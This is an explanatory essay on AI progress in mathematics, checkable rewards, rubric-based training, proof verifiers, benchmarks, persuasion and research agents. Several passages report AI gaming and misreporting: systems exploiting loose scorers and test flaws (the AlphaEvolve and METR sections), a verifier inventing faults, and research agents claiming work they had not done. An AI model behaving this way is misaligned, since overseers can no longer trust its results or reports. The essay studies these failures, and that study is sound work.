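The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a place where the speed grows without limit in finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth fluid flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the proof. The company had heard rumours that other people had solved two of the prize problems, so it set its model to work on all the open ones. Groups of agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. Some groups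 tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

People intervened several times. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It later used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. It also switched to a further-trained version of the model. The winning group of about 10,000 agents finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean.

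The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens. Split evenly, that is 13 million per agent, about as much text as the employee in the earlier example read and wrote in six months. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on the public price of OpenAI's best available model.

Much of the approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they had built singularities by combining an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow. The combined flow needed an irregular outside force, which the prize problem doesn't allow, and the AI made that force smooth.

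Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were pursuing the same idea with AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI or its agents knew more about their work than the company admits. OpenAI denies having seen it, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Either way, the singularity was a new result. It is harder to say that the system surpassed the best experts, because people were close behind it, although they also used AI.

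The Lean code compiles, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the community seems to agree the proof is correct. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but no program has checked the argument in the 166-page paper.

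In November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported at the time that nobody outside the team had checked it.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

One famous proof could reflect a lucky choice of problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out.

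Independent checking has been uneven. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field, found seven interesting, and noted that only one had a Lean proof. By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in those without Lean proofs.

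In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading every Lean proof in the release and checking that each was internally consistent, though he doesn't claim to understand them. His check rules out faulty steps, but someone who knows the subject still has to confirm that each formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

The published results are also selective, because they leave out thousands of problems that the model failed on. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish those too. Without them, nobody can tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on. Several mathematicians suspect that the model made up some of the questions itself, because the questions are too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. Answering an obscure question that nobody had worked on produces a new result, but it is weak evidence that the model is better than the best experts.

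OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. It published the model's work on two of them: the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast algorithms can be. For the third, part of another Millennium problem, it has shown a 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, so for now it counts only as a claim.

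### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of his zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. In August 2026 Claude failed to prove this when asked, but found a related result while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

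On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after checking four things:

- The formal statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, which number theorists had already examined.
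- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separate proof checkers accepted the file. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result, if standard set theory is sound.

This checking leaves almost no doubt that the theorem is correct. It is about as thorough as checking gets, and much more thorough than what most of the October results have received.

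It is less clear who deserves the credit. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then got ahead of him and supplied key steps in areas where he admits he is not an expert. He says his summary of those steps "might make zero sense". By his account, both contributed, but Claude did most of what no person had been able to do.

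Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis first. He had shown colleagues his work on a 900-page draft proof some months earlier, and Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, AI would have matched the best human expert on this problem, not passed him.

Some people would deny that the November result is a full proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people understanding, which 17 million lines of code do not. Buzzard has likewise complained that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. They are right that an explanation is missing, but Lean cannot check for one. The system has still settled whether the statement is true, which mathematicians had failed to do in 167 years, except possibly in Masullo's draft.

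### Evolving programs

Many problems have no single right answer, but their solutions can be scored, for example by how fast a program runs or how tightly some circles fit into a square. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is designed for these problems. People supply a starting program and a second program that scores it. A language model, whose weights never change, proposes changes to the program. The scorer runs each new version, and the best versions go into a collection that supplies examples for the model's next proposals.

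AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. These are new results, though usually small improvements on a number that few people had been trying to beat.

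DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. It performed worse without the evolutionary search, and worse when a small model made all the proposals, so both search and model scale contributed.

Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and two colleagues later tried the system on 67 problems and found that it was good at exploiting loosely written scorers. If a scorer allowed small errors in distance, for instance, the system might put many points in nearly the same place. The researchers had to write stricter scorers, which is the kind of skilled human work Brooks wanted counted.

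TTT-Discover, a system from January 2026, also trains the model on the problem while it searches. Using an open model, it beat earlier records on several of the same kinds of problem for a few hundred dollars per problem. Learning therefore seems to improve search even on a single problem, though the two systems used different models and budgets.

Programming contests allow a direct comparison with people. In July 2025 an OpenAI model came second to a human, Przemysław Dębiak, in a ten-hour contest on optimisation problems. Two months later OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems of the leading university contest, in which the best human team solved 11.

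### Which ingredients did the work

| System | Learning | Search and tools | What checked the answer | What people chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Self-play only | Tree search | Rules of the game | Game, network, form of search |
| AlphaProof | Human text and proofs, then RL | Tree search, practice on variants | Lean | Source problems, translation of the Olympiad questions |
| AlphaEvolve | Pretrained model, fixed during the search | Evolution of programs, running code | Scoring program | Problem, score, starting program |
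| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes | Not disclosed in detail | About 10,000 agents, code, stored web pages | Lean, after the proof was found | Problem, division into groups, sharing of ideas |
| Alpöge and Claude on Riemann | Not disclosed in detail | Not disclosed in detail | Lean | Problem and general approach |

Only AlphaZero shows that scale and a checkable reward are enough by themselves, and it had advantages that the mathematical systems lacked. Even random self-play produces some wins and losses, so the program has something to learn from at the start. The mathematical systems all started from human text.

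Outsiders know the least about the methods behind the most impressive results. OpenAI has not published how it trained the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, so outsiders can't tell how much RL with verifiable rewards, more pretraining, and the arrangement of agents each contributed. The same is true of the internal version of Claude that Alpöge used.

A checker can also help even if it isn't used in training. If a model finds a correct proof once in 3,000 independent attempts, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include one, and Lean can identify it. (OpenAI's agents were not independent, since they exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem.) Even if RL only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, that could make a new discovery practical.

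OpenAI estimates that the average result in the October release took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If that is right, most of those results took far less effort than Navier–Stokes, and much of the ability must have come from the model's training rather than from techniques added around it. Without the prompts, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the runs to check the estimate.

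## What happens where answers are hard to check?

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite an estimate that 56% of what people do with language models is open-ended, such as asking for advice, brainstorming or creative writing. They say the gap between models' performance on this kind of work and on mathematics or code has widened as laboratories have scaled up RL. A task can be hard to check for at least four reasons:

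- There may be no agreed answer. Two good editors can disagree about which of two stories is better.
- The check may be slow or costly. It can take years to find out whether a business plan was any good.
- The task may be hard to repeat. RL compares many attempts from the same starting point, and a candidate can fight an election only once.
- A system may be able to pass the check without doing the task, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test results and computes nothing.

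Many tasks have only some of these problems. Ordering something from a website, for example, has a clear right outcome that takes seconds to check, but it is hard to practise.

### Why computer use fell behind coding

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asked why models had improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at coding. He thinks this is partly because pretraining data contains fewer good examples of software use, and because video takes up a lot of context. But he puts more weight on whether a task is "grindable". To train a model to add a feature to a program, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the code and compare the results. A thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon will detect and block them. The developer has to build a copy of the site first, which takes a lot of work.

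When he wrote this in June 2026, scores on the best-known test of computer use, OSWorld, were already high. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 13 points above Gemini 3 Flash. These results fit Patel's explanation, since OSWorld runs on virtual machines that researchers can copy and reset.

The tests have since become harder. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the new version takes an agent more than 250 steps per task on average, up from fewer than 30, and includes 31 websites hosted by the testers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the median time for a person as 1.6 hours. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, August 2026) reports scores of 73% for an agent called Sai and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can either count only finished tasks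 or give partial credit, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both kinds of score. It is unclear which kind the 73% is.

Checking only the end result may also make agents seem more capable than they are. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) describes a test that divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis) reports that agents still did much worse than people on long tasks in a live November test covering phones and computers.

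Patel expects models to get good at computer use once they can write accurate copies of applications themselves, which would also be good practice for coding. That seems likely, because when a task takes place in software, better coding can provide the copies needed for repeated practice. Developers already have some copies, and HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* describes a test with replicas of Amazon and DoorDash.

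### Mathematics and the rest of the world

Answers are harder to check in most fields than in software. Patel asked Sutton why developers couldn't extend the training used for models that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad to other fields. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is "more like standard planning", whereas "the empirical world has to be learned".

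A theorem prover can work out what follows from its axioms without observing anything, but a model that sets a shop's prices can't deduce how customers will react to an increase. It has to raise the price to find out, and it can't undo the test, because customers will have seen the higher price. A simulated shop would only reflect its designers' assumptions about customers. Pretraining text does provide many second-hand observations of customers, but these will be least useful in new situations.

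Patel's examples are starting a business, trading, and winning court cases or elections. In each, the result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed to see which decision mattered. Beren Millidge told Patel in September that if AI disappoints, this will probably be why. Models would become extremely good at anything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap between simulation and reality would limit their effect. He thinks this outcome is unlikely, because RL already produces some generalisation.

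### Rewards from a checklist

Where there is no answer key, a language model can act as the judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the judge a separate checklist, or rubric, for every question:

1. A strong model reads the question and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
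3. The judge decides which criteria each answer meets. The reward is Σwⱼcⱼ / Σwⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a total of 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the problem too quickly is risky. Suppose a model calculates 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it:

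| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem at first | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the readings call for caution | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No |

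The answer scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, even though its advice could harm the patient. A safe answer would score much higher, so training would normally favour it. But GRPO only compares answers within a group, so if all sixteen recommended the full dose, training would reinforce the one with the best arithmetic. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single mark.

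One test of the method used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. In one comparison, a model trained on a judge's marks out of ten scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving the judge a rubric written without one raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on the reference answer did best, at 35.9%, slightly ahead of rubrics written by people. So the method works best when somebody has already written a good answer, and helps less with questions nobody can answer yet.

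GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. That can't explain a smaller improvement on a multiple-choice science test, where the model scored up to 7% higher than with plain marks.

A fixed rubric can also stop being a useful training signal. When Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write stories this way, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve according to a stronger judge.

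Their remedy uses a frozen copy of the original model to compare the stories in pairs. A story's reward on each criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The training program also adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest one gets half the total weight and the older ones share the rest, so the reward changes before the model can exploit it.

The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred the trained model to the original in 70.5% of comparisons. On one writing benchmark, its stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric, but on another the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3. The judge was no stronger than the writer, which supports the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. But the original model has only four billion parameters, and beating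 it is much easier than writing better than a good novelist.

### Training a model to check proofs

Proofs in ordinary prose are easier, because experts largely agree on whether one is correct, though checking takes time. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to do the checking:

1. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally wrong).
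2. A verifier learned by RL to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade.
3. The verifier could earn full marks by predicting the right grade and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real. With its help, the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
4. A proof-writing model then trained with the verifier's grade as its main reward. It also had to grade its own proof.
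5. As the proofs became harder to judge, the verifier checked each one many times and the meta-verifier reviewed the faults it reported. The results became training data for a better verifier.

If the proof and the self-assessment follow the required format, the writer's reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

where s is the verifier's grade, s′ is the writer's own grade, and m measures how accurately the writer describes the faults. If the writer calls a worthless proof perfect, it earns nothing. An accurate account of the faults earns 0.24, and a correct proof that the writer recognises as correct earns 1. This gives the model a reason to look for mistakes and fix them before it finishes.

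The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts assessed its proofs. The system started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and could revise them for up to 16 rounds.

### When the verifier is wrong

Suppose a verifier passes every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 95% of the proofs that pass are correct, but if it is right once in a hundred attempts, only 17% are. The verifier is therefore much less useful on hard problems, which are the ones a model most needs to learn from. If one kind of wrong proof passes regularly, training will also make it more common.

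Repeated checking removes only random errors. If each check has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is less than one in a million. But if the verifier has never learned to recognise that kind of flaw, 64 checks are no better than one. In Shao and colleagues' automatic labelling, a proof gets full marks when no check finds a real fault, and then becomes training data for the next verifier, so a blind spot can survive from one round to the next. They report that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements, and they used no human grades in the last two rounds.

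Checks by a program can fail too. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a software task takes people when the model can complete such tasks half the time. The model exploited flaws in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model that METR had tried in the same harness. These are METR's estimates, all from the same data:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
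|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the attempts gives a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Software is supposed to be one of the easiest fields to check, so even a task that a program can check in principle may have a bad check in practice. If developers used such checks as rewards without catching the cheating, training would encourage cheating.

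### Does the skill carry over?

Bad or missing checks would matter less if models could learn skills on easy-to-check tasks and use them elsewhere. There is little controlled evidence on this so far. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics improved some other skills and damaged others, and the pattern differed between models.

Even within mathematics, Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and judged them valid. Finding the right number and proving a theorem are closely related skills, so this result gives some reason to doubt that training in mathematics will teach a model how to run a business. However, they report it as an observation, not as a controlled test.

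*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes an experiment that combined checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either kind of reward alone, which suggests that the model learned something from each that it didn't learn from the other.

Chetan Rane of Scale AI, who sees limits to how far RL generalises, also told Kantrowitz that models were diverging, as some laboratories concentrated on coding and others on business or consumer uses. The choice of focus would matter little if skills learned in one area carried over freely to others.

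OpenAI's November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra show progress on professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a legal test in which a document must meet every requirement to pass, and an invented citation reduces the score to zero. OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But OpenAI designed the model for professional projects and trained it to follow professionals' templates, so little of the result may come from transfer from mathematics or code. The result also shows how much legal work people can turn into a list of requirements.

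### Persuasion and research

AI already persuades people better than experts do, at least in writing, even though no program can prove that an argument is persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a person, and rate it again. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to charity by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

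Most of AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over coached debaters disappeared.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

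Persuasion has no agreed right answer, but researchers can easily measure whether people change their opinions, and they can repeat the experiment with thousands of people. In these experiments, persuasion depended on how many factual claims the AI or person made, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. If developers used changes of opinion as a reward, they would therefore have to add a separate reward for telling the truth.

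AI agents have done much worse at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs for each. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the engineering. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

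The agents had sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. John Schulman told Patel that models still "can't check themselves well enough", but these agents also failed to act on the reviews they received.

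Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could eventually serve as rewards for RL. However, the agents' own reviews rejected every draft, so nobody knows whether they would recognise a good paper. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, so it can't show how often agents would fail at research in general. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness gave much the same result.

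The difference between persuasion and research probably has more to do with how the work is structured than with whether a right answer exists. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, the other person's replies showed how it was going, and offering many relevant facts worked well. The research agents had to decide what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach, and producing more text didn't help with either.

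Newer models have not solved this. In October, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, reported on nine agents that each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions proposed by scientists who had worked on the originals. The scientists also helped set the conditions for success, which the agents could read in advance. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they claimed work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records. Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant misrepresentation of this kind, but Lee and colleagues used a strict standard, under which a single failed item failed the whole check. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none. Astra was also the judge, so its lead needs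 confirmation from another judge.
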